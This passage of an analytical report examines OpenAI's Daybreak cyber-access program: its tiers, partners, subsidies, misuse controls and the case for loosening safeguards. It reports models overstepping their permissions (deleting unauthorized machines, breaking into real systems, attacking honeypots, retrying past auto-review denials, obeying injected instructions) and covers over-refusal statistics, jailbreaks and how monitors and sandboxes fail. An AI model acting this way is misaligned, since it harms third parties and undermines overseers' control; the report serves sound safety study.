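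A prospective partner fills in an interest form, and OpenAI contacts the company if its plans suit the program. The partner builds and tests its product or service with help from OpenAI's engineers, who also work on the safeguards, and then launches it. OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* warns that submitting the form does not guarantee a place in the program, access to the models, or a launch date.

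Partners can offer customers a **product integration** or a **managed service**. With an integration, the partner builds the model into a security tool to do a limited set of tasks. For example, a bank's analyst might click on an alert in a monitoring product and get an explanation and a suggested fix. The analyst has no open chat window in which to request an exploit.

In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model. The same bank might hire a consultancy to examine its payment software. The consultants would query the model, check its findings and give the bank a report with proposed patches.

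OpenAI stresses that access to the underlying models stays with the partner in either case, which removes most of the apparent conflict with the ban on customer-facing use. The ban stops approved organizations from passing a less restricted model on to people OpenAI hasn't vetted. Partners have separate permission to sell the model's results through a product or service developed with OpenAI, but their customers still can't use the model freely.

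Integrations are the harder case because a customer's click triggers a request to the model. The separation between customers and the model depends on how tightly the partner limits what customers can request and receive. A text box that accepted any question would give them nearly the same access as using the model directly.

The terms are least clear for freelancers, such as an individual with Blue who tests clients' websites for a living. OpenAI's main help page allows work on other people's systems with explicit authorization, and the clients would receive a report, not access to the model. The guide for organizations excludes security services, but it may not apply to a person working alone. The main page also limits Daybreak to "approved internal use", however, and it is unclear what counts as internal for a one-person business. A freelancer would do well to ask OpenAI before taking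 on paid work with Blue.

Some partners were still at an early stage when OpenAI named them. A Cisco executive said in August that the company was exploring how to integrate the models, and Akamai said it was evaluating ways to use them. SpecterOps, which had early access to Red's GPT-5.6-Cyber, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI published these comments, so they aren't independent evidence.

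By September 3, partners were announcing more than 35 products and services through OpenAI's Daybreak Defense Network. The network includes Cisco and the login company Okta, which wasn't among the original 16, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. A company without its own security specialists may find it more realistic to buy one of these services than to apply for Blue and learn to use it.

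### Subsidized access for essential services

Many organizations that could pass the review can't afford to use the models much, or have nobody with time to run them. Water systems, electricity providers and local governments have long lacked the money and staff for good cyber defense, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). On September 3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a meeting of 300 security leaders that the company would commit $1 billion to Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, a program for such organizations.

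The program gives priority to water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software. Other organizations with limited security resources may qualify. OpenAI started the program in the United States and said it intended to expand to partner countries within weeks.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* describes the commitment as credit against OpenAI's own products, not cash. The credit presumably costs OpenAI less than its face value, because the company pays for the computing and not the retail price. OpenAI first says that the $1 billion also covers training, technical support and partnerships, but later refers to "$1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access".

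OpenAI wants recipients to use the money within six months, which looks ambitious. If it divided the full amount equally among 2,000 organizations, the total in Daybreak at the time of the announcement, each would get $500,000. At GPT-6 Sol's price of $2 per million input tokens, that would pay for 250 billion input tokens. A program with a million lines of code might come to roughly 10 million tokens, so each organization could have the model read such a program 25,000 times. Real use would use up the credit much faster, because output costs more and agents constantly reread their material. Even so, a small water utility would struggle to spend its share, and OpenAI will probably need many more recipients, or some very heavy users, to meet its target.

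The credit might pay for the kind of work done under an earlier, much smaller offer. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free API credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. OpenAI says teams used this support to review code and system settings, write patches and confirm that the fixes worked while the water kept running.

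Because credits don't help a utility that has nobody to use them, OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which shares threat intelligence with thousands of US public-sector organizations and helps them with incidents. The pilot gives an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders Daybreak access, training and hands-on assistance.

Applicants fill in a form saying what their organization protects and how the credits would help. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* asks them not to include details of actual vulnerabilities and warns that applying guarantees neither funding nor access to the models. A small utility could therefore get credits but still have to pass OpenAI's review, or pass the review without getting credits. If the utility is publicly owned, it should at least get access to Blue under the September agreement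 once OpenAI has verified that it is a government entity.

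## What controls apply after approval

In its August announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, "whether from misuse or misalignment". Misuse means using the model to do harm, such as breaking into a competitor's network. Misalignment here means that the model goes beyond what its user allowed. For example, an analyst might tell an agent to test one server, and the agent might find nothing there and try another.

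Deliberate misuse and straying agents need different controls. Vetting users and threatening to ban them may deter misuse, but an honest, well-vetted analyst can still run an agent that strays into other people's systems. A sandbox can keep the agent out of those systems, but it won't stop a malicious user who controls the sandbox.

### Rules against misuse

Approved users must accept the Cyber Abuse Policy's ban on malicious or unauthorized work, and they are responsible for keeping their work lawful and within the approved scope. They must use the organization, workspace and API project named in their approval.

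OpenAI also uses legal attestations, which are formal statements that something is true, such as that the user has permission to test the systems. Its August announcement doesn't give the wording. An attestation won't stop someone who is willing to lie, but it should make it easier for OpenAI to justify removing that person's access.

The internal-use rule, which bars ordinary customers from passing their access on to outsiders, also limits misuse. Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service chatbot through the same API organization as its security team. If the shop enabled Blue for the chatbot's project, any visitor might get the looser treatment without being vetted by OpenAI. OpenAI therefore tells such companies to enable Daybreak only for internal projects and staff.

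### Monitoring and stored data

OpenAI relies partly on monitoring to find people who break these rules. It scans conversations as they happen and also runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across multiple conversations. For example, a user might ask about a company's login page on Monday, a flaw in its software on Wednesday and ways to move between its servers on Friday. Each request could come from a defender, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in.

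This kind of monitoring depends on data retention. A classifier can check each request as it arrives, but it can't connect that request with earlier ones unless some record of them remains. Human reviewers also need a record to investigate a complaint or decide whether a block was a mistake.

Some API customers have Zero Data Retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts and answers after processing them. Security teams have good reason to want this, since their prompts may contain customer records, attack logs or details of unfixed flaws. A stored collection of such prompts would be a valuable target for thieves.

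Approval for Daybreak doesn't include Zero Data Retention, and OpenAI refers customers with questions to their OpenAI contact. A project with Zero Data Retention can still use GPT-6 Cyber, a Red model, if the customer sets up Private Safety Processing. The name suggests a way to run safety checks without the usual storage, but the help page doesn't explain how it works or say whether Blue requires it too. A hospital that wants both Blue and Zero Data Retention would have to ask OpenAI what monitoring would remain.

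The most severe penalty for misuse is loss of access, since OpenAI can suspend or ban accounts under its general safeguards. The Daybreak help page, however, covers loss of access only for failing to meet account-security requirements. It doesn't cover what happens to a company when one employee misuses Blue. OpenAI might remove that employee, or it might withdraw the whole company's approval, which would leave the rest of the security team without Blue until the matter was settled.

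### When the model exceeds its permission

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that GPT-5.6 Sol goes beyond its users' intent more often than GPT-5.5 did. The company cut off records of its own staff's coding work partway through and had both models continue from the same point. Another model simulated the software tools' responses so that nothing real could break. A monitor then rated the severity of each continuation from 0 to 4.

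OpenAI mainly compared Sol and GPT-5.5 on severity 3 behavior, which a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Sol behaved this way more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI saw no severity 4 behavior, which it defines as actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

In one case during OpenAI's internal use, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a larger one). Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking. It shut down programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone, and stopped when the user objected.

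OpenAI attributes most of this behavior to the model's eagerness to finish the task and its assumption that it may do anything not clearly prohibited. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence at high reasoning levels contributes. Instructions that urge the model to keep going can make the problem worse. This is a difficulty for security work, which often involves trying one approach after another until one works.

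The July card's discussion describes the rates as low but gives no numbers. OpenAI published some in September. In a simulation of 50,319 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged 66 of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses (0.131%) and 42 of GPT-6 Sol's (0.083%) at severity 3 or above. If the two models were equally prone to such behavior, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time.

At these rates, a security team that gave its agents 200 tasks a day would see a serious flag about every four days with GPT-5.6 Sol and about every six with GPT-6 Sol. This estimate is rough because OpenAI's staff were mostly writing software rather than attacking it, each simulated response covered only the last turn of a task, and the monitor can be wrong.

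### Three incidents in the summer of 2026

In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while working on a task in OpenAI's test environments. OpenAI said in August that neither GPT-5.6-Cyber nor any other model it planned to release soon was involved. That statement doesn't cover models already on sale, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sol exceeded its permission in the AISI evaluation in which agents acted against real people and organizations. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) explained that AISI had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and which systems were off limits. AISI had also given the agents internet access to download tools, but hadn't said what else they could or couldn't use it for.

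Sol opened accounts with outside internet services and reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view. Separately, it made a server containing exploit code reachable from the internet. That setup didn't work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it. AISI began the evaluation on July 25, noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, and contained the activity within about an hour.

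An incident at the testing company Irregular had a different cause. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real website's address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. OpenAI doesn't identify the model.

Better training to respect scope might have prevented Sol's actions at AISI. It would have helped much less at Irregular, where the model attacked the target it had been given, which turned out to be real. Working isolation would have prevented that attack regardless of the model's judgment. Both testers ran their models in special configurations, so the incidents don't show how often Blue users would have similar trouble. But Blue users also run capable agents with some of the usual safeguards loosened.

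### Isolation, scope and oversight

OpenAI recommends that customers isolate their security work and regularly test whether the isolation holds. Irregular's error shows why testing matters. A team can try to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox before starting an agent there, and again whenever someone changes the network.

OpenAI also advises customers to specify which systems and actions they have authorized. For a patch test, the instructions might name one test server, allow the agent to run a proof of concept there, and forbid it to contact anything else. Sol tends to treat anything that isn't prohibited as allowed, so a list of permitted targets may not be enough unless customers also state that everything else is off limits.

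Such a statement greatly reduced attacks on outside targets in an AISI experiment that OpenAI describes in the Astra system card. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult security challenges in a simulated environment that appeared to have internet access. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled out internet access. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might behave differently in a real one.

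A written scope works only if the model follows it. OpenAI recommends enforcing it with scoped permissions, which are technical limits on what the agent can do. If the agent's permissions cover only one folder and one test server, it can't reach a supplier's network even if it tries, as long as the limits work.

**Auto-review** is a further check in Codex, where the agent normally works in a sandbox. Before the agent runs a command that needs elevated permission, a second model reviews the command. The reviewer can block a command that carries a significant risk of damage, and it then instructs the agent not to try anything similar. OpenAI urges Daybreak customers to use auto-review instead of full-access mode, and organizations can adapt the review policy to their own work.

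Auto-review can't catch everything because it checks only actions that need permission to leave the sandbox. If an administrator has already given the sandbox access to the whole company network, a scan of the wrong server may go unreviewed. Teams that build their own agents through the API don't get Codex's auto-review automatically and would need an equivalent.

The agent also has to accept the reviewer's decision. OpenAI tested this in September by starting test runs just after auto-review had denied the model permission. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 7.3% of runs, nearly always by resending a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Sol never tried to get around the denial, and GPT-6 Luna tried but never succeeded.

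Models were much worse at respecting barriers in the working environment, such as an "access denied" error. In the first version of OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the forbidden task in 64% of runs. GPT-6 Sol did only modestly better in a later version of the test. Most of these cases were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the system-level controls that might have stopped them. Even so, a team can't assume that an agent will stop when it gets an error message.

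For higher-risk work, OpenAI recommends additional monitoring and human oversight. A person has to be available to answer the agent's questions, since a script that replies "continue" overnight provides no real oversight. In AISI's simulated challenges, Astra asked for permission in 81% of the cases where it went out of scope or seemed likely to, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Its reasoning sometimes identified the messages as automated.

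OpenAI requires some of these controls and only advises others:

| Control | Status for Blue | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Abuse Policy | Required | Misuse |
| Authorized systems only | Required | Both |
| Internal use only | Required, with separate terms for partners | Misuse |
| Hardware security key | Required for individual accounts | Misuse through a stolen account |
| Auto-review in Codex | Strongly encouraged | Misalignment |
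| Isolated environment | Advised | Misalignment |
| Defined scope and scoped permissions | Advised | Misalignment |
| Human oversight | Advised for higher-risk work | Misalignment |

The technical controls on the agent are optional, even though the user is responsible if the agent leaves the authorized systems. OpenAI has some reason not to require the same setup for everyone. A malware analyst may need a machine with no connections, while an incident responder may have to work on the production system that an intruder has entered. But OpenAI could require Blue users to turn on auto-review in Codex, which already includes it. By leaving the choice to customers, OpenAI relies most on the judgment of small teams that may have little experience with agents.

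OpenAI itself monitors some models for misalignment. When it released Astra, it said it would monitor all the work the model does with tools for outside customers. It said GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna would have the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, so it isn't clear that this monitoring extends to the models most Blue customers use with reduced refusals.

### GPT-6 Cyber's scope test

In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra, and said it had trained the model to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying "within the scope that researchers set". The model belongs to Red, so Blue users can't get it.

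OpenAI tested this training with ExploitGym Honeypot, which draws on the Hugging Face incident. The model has to break into a very difficult target surrounded by supporting services that are easier to compromise but that it has no permission to attack. These services act as a honeypot, a decoy meant to attract attackers, because they give the model an easier way to cheat. Attacking any of them counts as a scope violation.

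*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber went out of scope in 0.07% of the graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. These runs didn't include the safety instructions that OpenAI uses in deployment. With those instructions added, GPT-6 Cyber had no violations.

The improvement over GPT-5.6-Cyber is large, but the extra benefit of the instructions is uncertain. If OpenAI did about 1,400 runs with the instructions and the true violation rate were still 0.07%, it would see no violations more than a third of the time.

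OpenAI has published results from a similar test for three models that Blue covers:

| Model | Reduced refusals with Blue | Runs with an attack on the honeypot | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 59.6% | September |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | None | September |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | None | September |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | 5.51% | November |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | 0.07%, or none with safety instructions | November |

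The September and November figures may not be directly comparable. For the September test, OpenAI chose the hardest problems, where models have the most incentive to cheat, and ran the models at maximum reasoning effort without the usual cyber safeguards. GPT-5.6-Cyber is built on GPT-5.6 Sol, yet its violation rate is less than a tenth of Sol's. Either its extra training made it much better at staying in scope, or the November test was easier to pass.

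In the September test, GPT-5.6 Sol successfully attacked the honeypot in 53.0% of runs and solved the assigned problem honestly in only 0.3%. GPT-6 Sol never attacked the honeypot. A Blue team therefore has good reason to choose GPT-6 Sol for unsupervised work on hard problems, even though GPT-5.6 Sol reached higher maximum scores on some exploit benchmarks.

OpenAI warns that a score of zero on this test doesn't mean a model will respect every boundary. Astra, the model GPT-6 Cyber is built on, also never attacked the honeypot, but it went after outside targets in 12% of AISI's runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet.

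GPT-6 Sol sometimes follows improper instructions that it finds while working. OpenAI gave it a web-browsing task in which it could find a message board with instructions to take forbidden actions, such as disclosing private information. GPT-6 Sol took one of those actions in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, compared with 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Astra or GPT-6 Luna. An incident responder's agent may read text that an intruder wrote, so teams that use GPT-6 Sol for incident response still need to limit what it can send out and change.

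## Does the case for looser limits hold?

OpenAI's case for Daybreak Blue comes down to four premises, though the company has never set it out this way:

1. Attackers will soon have AI comparable to OpenAI's.
2. Standard safeguards block useful defensive work.
3. Vetting separates defenders from attackers well enough.
4. Defenders can turn access into fixes before attackers catch up.

If all four premises are true, OpenAI should give verified defenders looser limits now. The premises come from the August announcement and OpenAI's April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). The evidence that safeguards block defenders is good, but the evidence on vetting is poor because most of it would have to come from OpenAI. If OpenAI approves some bad users, the case holds only if Blue adds little to what they could do anyway.

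### How soon attackers will catch up

Attackers blocked by the safeguards on a closed model, which runs only on servers its developer controls, can use an open-weight model instead. Anyone can download, modify and privately run an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor users or withdraw it. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

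Three groups put this gap at about half a year for cyber skills. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put it at six to seven months on its *Open-weight models* page on October 16, 2026. The leading open-weight model on its cyber index was then GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai. Lyptus Research, which measured models up to early 2026, found a gap of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

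AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated intrusion, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI has few such simulations, so it considers the second comparison weaker, but a real intrusion is more like The Last Ones than a short task.

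These models' safeguards did little to stop testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got around the refusals by asking again. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Attackers have begun using freely available AI. In August, researchers at Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Talos, the threat research team at the networking company Cisco, reported in a post, *The safety penalty*, that unnamed state-backed hackers moved to models on their own machines after AI companies banned them.

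None of this shows that attackers will soon match the models in Blue. Closed models made unusually large jumps in 2026, first with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April, then with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jumps. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In August, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* also noted that open-weight models hadn't reached the level of Mythos and Sol.

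Open-weight models may have nearly caught up with top US models at finding flaws while remaining well behind at exploiting them. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, just above GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.6%. But it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and completed 130 ExploitGym tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

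Subtracting Epoch AI's gap from GLM-5.3's August release date suggests that the model roughly matched the closed models of January or February, before the jumps. OpenAI published Sol's system card in July, so if the gap stays the same, an open-weight model would match Sol in January or February 2027. This projection relies on a single measured gap and could easily be off by several months.

OpenAI's argument doesn't depend on attackers catching up, though. In its April plan, the company points out that criminals can do real harm with mid-tier models. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that nobody can now keep powerful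 offensive AI from attackers. That is a good reason for defenders to hurry, but it isn't yet a reason to loosen anyone's limits, since a hospital could also prepare by installing the patches it already has.

### Whether standard safeguards block defenders

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had to investigate with a Chinese open-weight model. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its team first tried models from commercial providers, which it doesn't name. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands and exploits, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, rather than the days the company would normally expect.

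A small independent test suggests that OpenAI's filters became stricter in the spring. raesene (2026), in *Pentest Tests*, gave each model 15 minutes to break into a deliberately misconfigured Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run software together) and steal a private key. GPT-5.4 succeeded in four of six scenarios. OpenAI's content filter blocked the newer GPT-5.5 in all six before it ran any commands. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, succeeded in four. The test shows the filter stopping work on a practice target, but it doesn't show what Blue's users gain, because OpenAI assigns penetration testing to Daybreak Red.

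The academic evidence has limited relevance to Blue. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, the study of student defenders, found that models refused 12.2% of all requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. All three models date from 2024. The study also identified refusals from the text of the models' answers, so it mostly measured refusals by the models themselves, whereas Blue mainly loosens the checks outside the model.

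The study's finding about stated authorization also deserves some caution. Models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of the rest, but students may have mentioned it more often when asking for something risky. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to omit authorization, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be chance, because a model that refuses once may comply on a second try, as AISI found with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

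Models can also fail to refuse attackers. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, tested a request to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, download the files and delete the logs. Three frontier models refused the request with one introduction and complied with another, although the requested actions were identical. An attacker could avoid a refusal just by finding an introduction that sounds harmless.

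A skeptic could argue from Hugging Face's experience that defenders don't need Blue. GLM-5.2 met the company's needs, and running it privately kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, but says it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

Hugging Face's business is hosting models, however. Cisco Talos notes that most security teams lack the specialists to run a model themselves, and that buying the processors can take months. An open-weight model may be good enough for reading logs, but it is less likely to prove that a difficult flaw is exploitable, the task on which GLM-5.3 lagged most. In OpenAI's September test, Blue raised Sol's completion rate on proof-of-concept exploits from 5% to 90%, which is the best evidence that the company's standard safeguards block this kind of work.

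### How well vetting separates defenders from attackers

Giving defenders better access to AI than attackers get is called differential access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a guide to the idea for AI developers, recommends making low-risk cyber abilities widely available, managing access to riskier ones and limiting the most dangerous to a few users. In one of its sample tiers, which closely resembles Blue, smaller security companies and independent researchers can create proof-of-concept exploits but can't get detailed plans for attacking a named target.

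The guide recommends choosing defenders by how much others depend on them and how well they can use and protect the model. OpenAI offers Blue to every verified US government body regardless of either criterion. In April, OpenAI's approach was closer to the guide's. The company said many small hospitals, towns and water utilities couldn't operate frontier cyber models themselves, and it planned to reach them through intermediaries such as security companies.

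Linder and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably work out a user's intent from a request, and an identity check doesn't reveal it either. A bad account can arise in three ways:

- **Theft.** *Asymmetry by Design* warns that approved defenders become valuable targets. OpenAI's hardware keys should stop many thefts of individual accounts, though not every theft of an API key.
- **Dishonest insiders.** A corrupt employee passes every identity check. OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces by September. If each gave Blue to 20 people and one in a thousand was dishonest (both invented figures), there would be 40 such insiders.
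- **Mistaken approval.** August's verification fault shows that OpenAI's process can go wrong, but not whether it let any attackers in.

OpenAI's August announcement and help pages don't say how often any of these happens.

### What a bad account costs

The harm from imperfect vetting depends on how many bad accounts there are and on what Blue adds for each:

extra harm = number of bad accounts × harm Blue adds per bad account

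The second factor is how much more damage an attacker does with Blue than they would have done with standard access, a jailbreak or an open-weight model.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose OpenAI has approved 10,000 accounts, and 50 of them are bad: thieves control 20, dishonest insiders hold 10, and OpenAI approved 20 by mistake. Each bad user would cause an average of $200,000 in damage a year without Blue and $300,000 with it, so Blue adds $100,000 per bad account, or $5 million in total. If Blue prevents $1,000 in damage a year for each of the 9,950 honest accounts, it prevents $9.95 million in total, and its net benefit is $4.95 million a year.

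| Bad accounts | Harm Blue adds for each | Total extra harm | Benefit to honest accounts | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $10,000 | $0.5 million | $9.95 million | +$9.45 million |
| 50 | $100,000 | $5 million | $9.95 million | +$4.95 million |
| 50 | $1 million | $50 million | $9.95 million | −$40.05 million |
| 200 | $10,000 | $2 million | $9.8 million | +$7.8 million |
| 200 | $100,000 | $20 million | $9.8 million | −$10.2 million |

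If Blue adds $100,000 in harm per bad account, the tier breaks even at about 99 bad accounts, or 1% of the total. The break-even point rises to about 909 bad accounts if the added harm is $10,000 each, and falls to about 10 if it is $1 million. Nobody can tell whether an error rate is acceptable without knowing how much the model helps an attacker.

How much a stolen Blue account helps depends partly on the attacker. A skilled one may already be able to get around the standard safeguards, since AISI often found universal jailbreaks within hours. A less skilled criminal, who couldn't find a jailbreak, gains more from the account. Even a skilled attacker might prefer a stolen account to a jailbreak, because OpenAI keeps fixing the jailbreaks it learns about.

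The case for looser limits also depends on what other tools attackers have. If open-weight models match Sol early in 2027, Blue will add little for a thief who could download something just as good. The benefit to honest users will shrink too, because they could download the same model. If the harm and the benefit shrink in proportion, the balance between them stays the same, though Blue matters less. But the harm should fall faster, because criminals can switch to a new open-weight model overnight, faster than many hospitals and banks can. That would make the tier easier to justify as its models age.

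The averages also don't show how much of the harm comes from rare disasters. Linder and colleagues point out that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. The $100,000 average could come from a 1% chance that a bad account causes an extra $10 million in damage. With 50 such accounts acting independently, the chance of a year with no disaster is 0.99^50, or about 61%. A first year without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that OpenAI's vetting works.

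OpenAI can reduce the damage by catching misused accounts early. The responses to abuse in its April plan include stricter blocking, lower usage limits and moving the user to a lower tier. These help only once OpenAI notices the abuse, and a thief who asks for the same things as the account's real owner may be hard to detect.

### Whether defenders can fix flaws in time

Firefox is the best evidence that defenders can use a head start. Its developer, Mozilla, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Anthropic reported that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in February, more than Mozilla received from all sources in any month of 2025.

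Few organizations could repeat this quickly. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both better models and Mozilla's own improved techniques for steering them and filtering out false leads. Mozilla also controls Firefox's code and can send updates directly to users. A water utility with flawed control software usually has to wait for the manufacturer to fix it, and may then have to shut down equipment to install the fix.

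Models can now find flaws faster than people can check and fix them. When OpenAI announced Blue, it was still working to disclose and fix more than 400 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found in the kernel, or core, of one popular operating system. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Only about a third of the issues in Patch the Planet had a patch by November. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and someone has to check every report, including the wrong ones.

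A published fix can help attackers until users install it, as in Irregular's sandbox test. On October 29, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, and the exploits needed only one click from the victim. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months, but that apparently isn't enough to protect people who are slow to update.

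A team that uses Blue to publish more fixes may briefly increase the danger to anyone who doesn't install them. OpenAI acknowledges in its April plan that inconsistent patching and outdated systems are existing weaknesses, and finding vulnerabilities faster won't fix either problem on its own.

Leaving the flaws alone would probably be worse, because attackers can look for them with the same open-weight models. In *a year to fix security*, the developer jyn credits Daybreak and Anthropic's similar program with doing "a lot of good", but warns that almost anyone with some savings can now run the smaller GLM-5.3-flash day and night. Blue also supports work that doesn't depend on a maintainer, such as writing detection rules and investigating break-ins.

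Defenders as a whole are unlikely to finish their fixes before attackers catch up, so the premise is too strong as stated. But OpenAI's case needs only a weaker premise, that each fix reaching users in time prevents some harm, even if thousands of others arrive late.

### Whether Blue is too timid

Someone who accepts OpenAI's argument could fairly ask why Blue doesn't go further. The company's April plan called for getting "the best available cyber-capable models" to trusted defenders quickly. In late November, Blue alone still didn't reduce refusals on GPT-6 Astra or any later general-purpose model, and GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue refused nearly all of the most advanced requests.

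The delay uses up much of defenders' head start. OpenAI found no clear improvement in cyber skills from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol, so the best cyber skills available in Blue at the end of November dated from about July. If open-weight models trail by six or seven months, a defender with only Blue had perhaps one to three months of that lead left. *Asymmetry by Design* describes a related danger, "offensive overhang", in which restrictions leave defenders without the latest abilities while adversaries steal or develop their own.

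Cisco Talos would go much further than adding newer models. It argues that organizations should control the safeguards on their own AI, and should have either a fallback for when a model refuses or a model that never refuses. Cisco's researchers are in a position to know how refusals affect security teams, but Cisco also sells security products and is a Daybreak partner.

The example with bad accounts suggests that the case may not hold for Astra. When the harm Blue adds per bad account rises tenfold, from $100,000 to $1 million, the tolerable number of bad accounts falls from about 99 to 10. A Critical model could plausibly raise the harm that much, which would justify limiting it to customers who have passed stronger checks. Agents that exceed their instructions are another reason for caution, since a more capable one could do more damage even when its user is honest.

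This answer doesn't apply to the later models that Blue excludes without a stated reason, so the charge of timidity is harder to dismiss for those models. The limit on advanced requests makes sense for organizations that can apply for Red, but it is hardest on freelance researchers, who can't.

### Whether OpenAI should decide who is a defender

Other critics object to the company's power over defenders, however loose the limits are. Cisco Talos also warns that a vendor's policy change could break a security team's work overnight. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "cybersecurity's kingmakers" in a headline.

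OpenAI's control over access gives it real power. Its partners can build products on models that unapproved competitors can't use, and individuals the system wrongly rejects can't appeal. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that unfair or unclear tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders and lead to lawsuits.

Someone has to decide how much help defenders get, though, and OpenAI would still be deciding that if it applied the same limits to everyone. Governments could do the vetting instead, and one already has to some extent. During the GPT-5.6 preview, only users the White House had approved got access, according to thezvi. An elected government has a better claim than a company to make such decisions, but a security researcher who lives in another country, or who has embarrassed officials by exposing flaws in their systems, may prefer to be vetted by OpenAI.

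Cisco Talos suggests that the companies in an industry could jointly pay for and govern an unrestricted model. It admits that the members would have to agree on rules and would all need the model at once during an industry-wide attack. A small company outside the group would still depend on someone else to decide what access it gets.

OpenAI could answer much of this objection while still deciding who gets access. It could publish its criteria and the number of applicants it rejects, and let someone outside the company hear appeals. None of these steps would require it to loosen Blue's safeguards or reveal how it detects misuse.

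### Three other approaches

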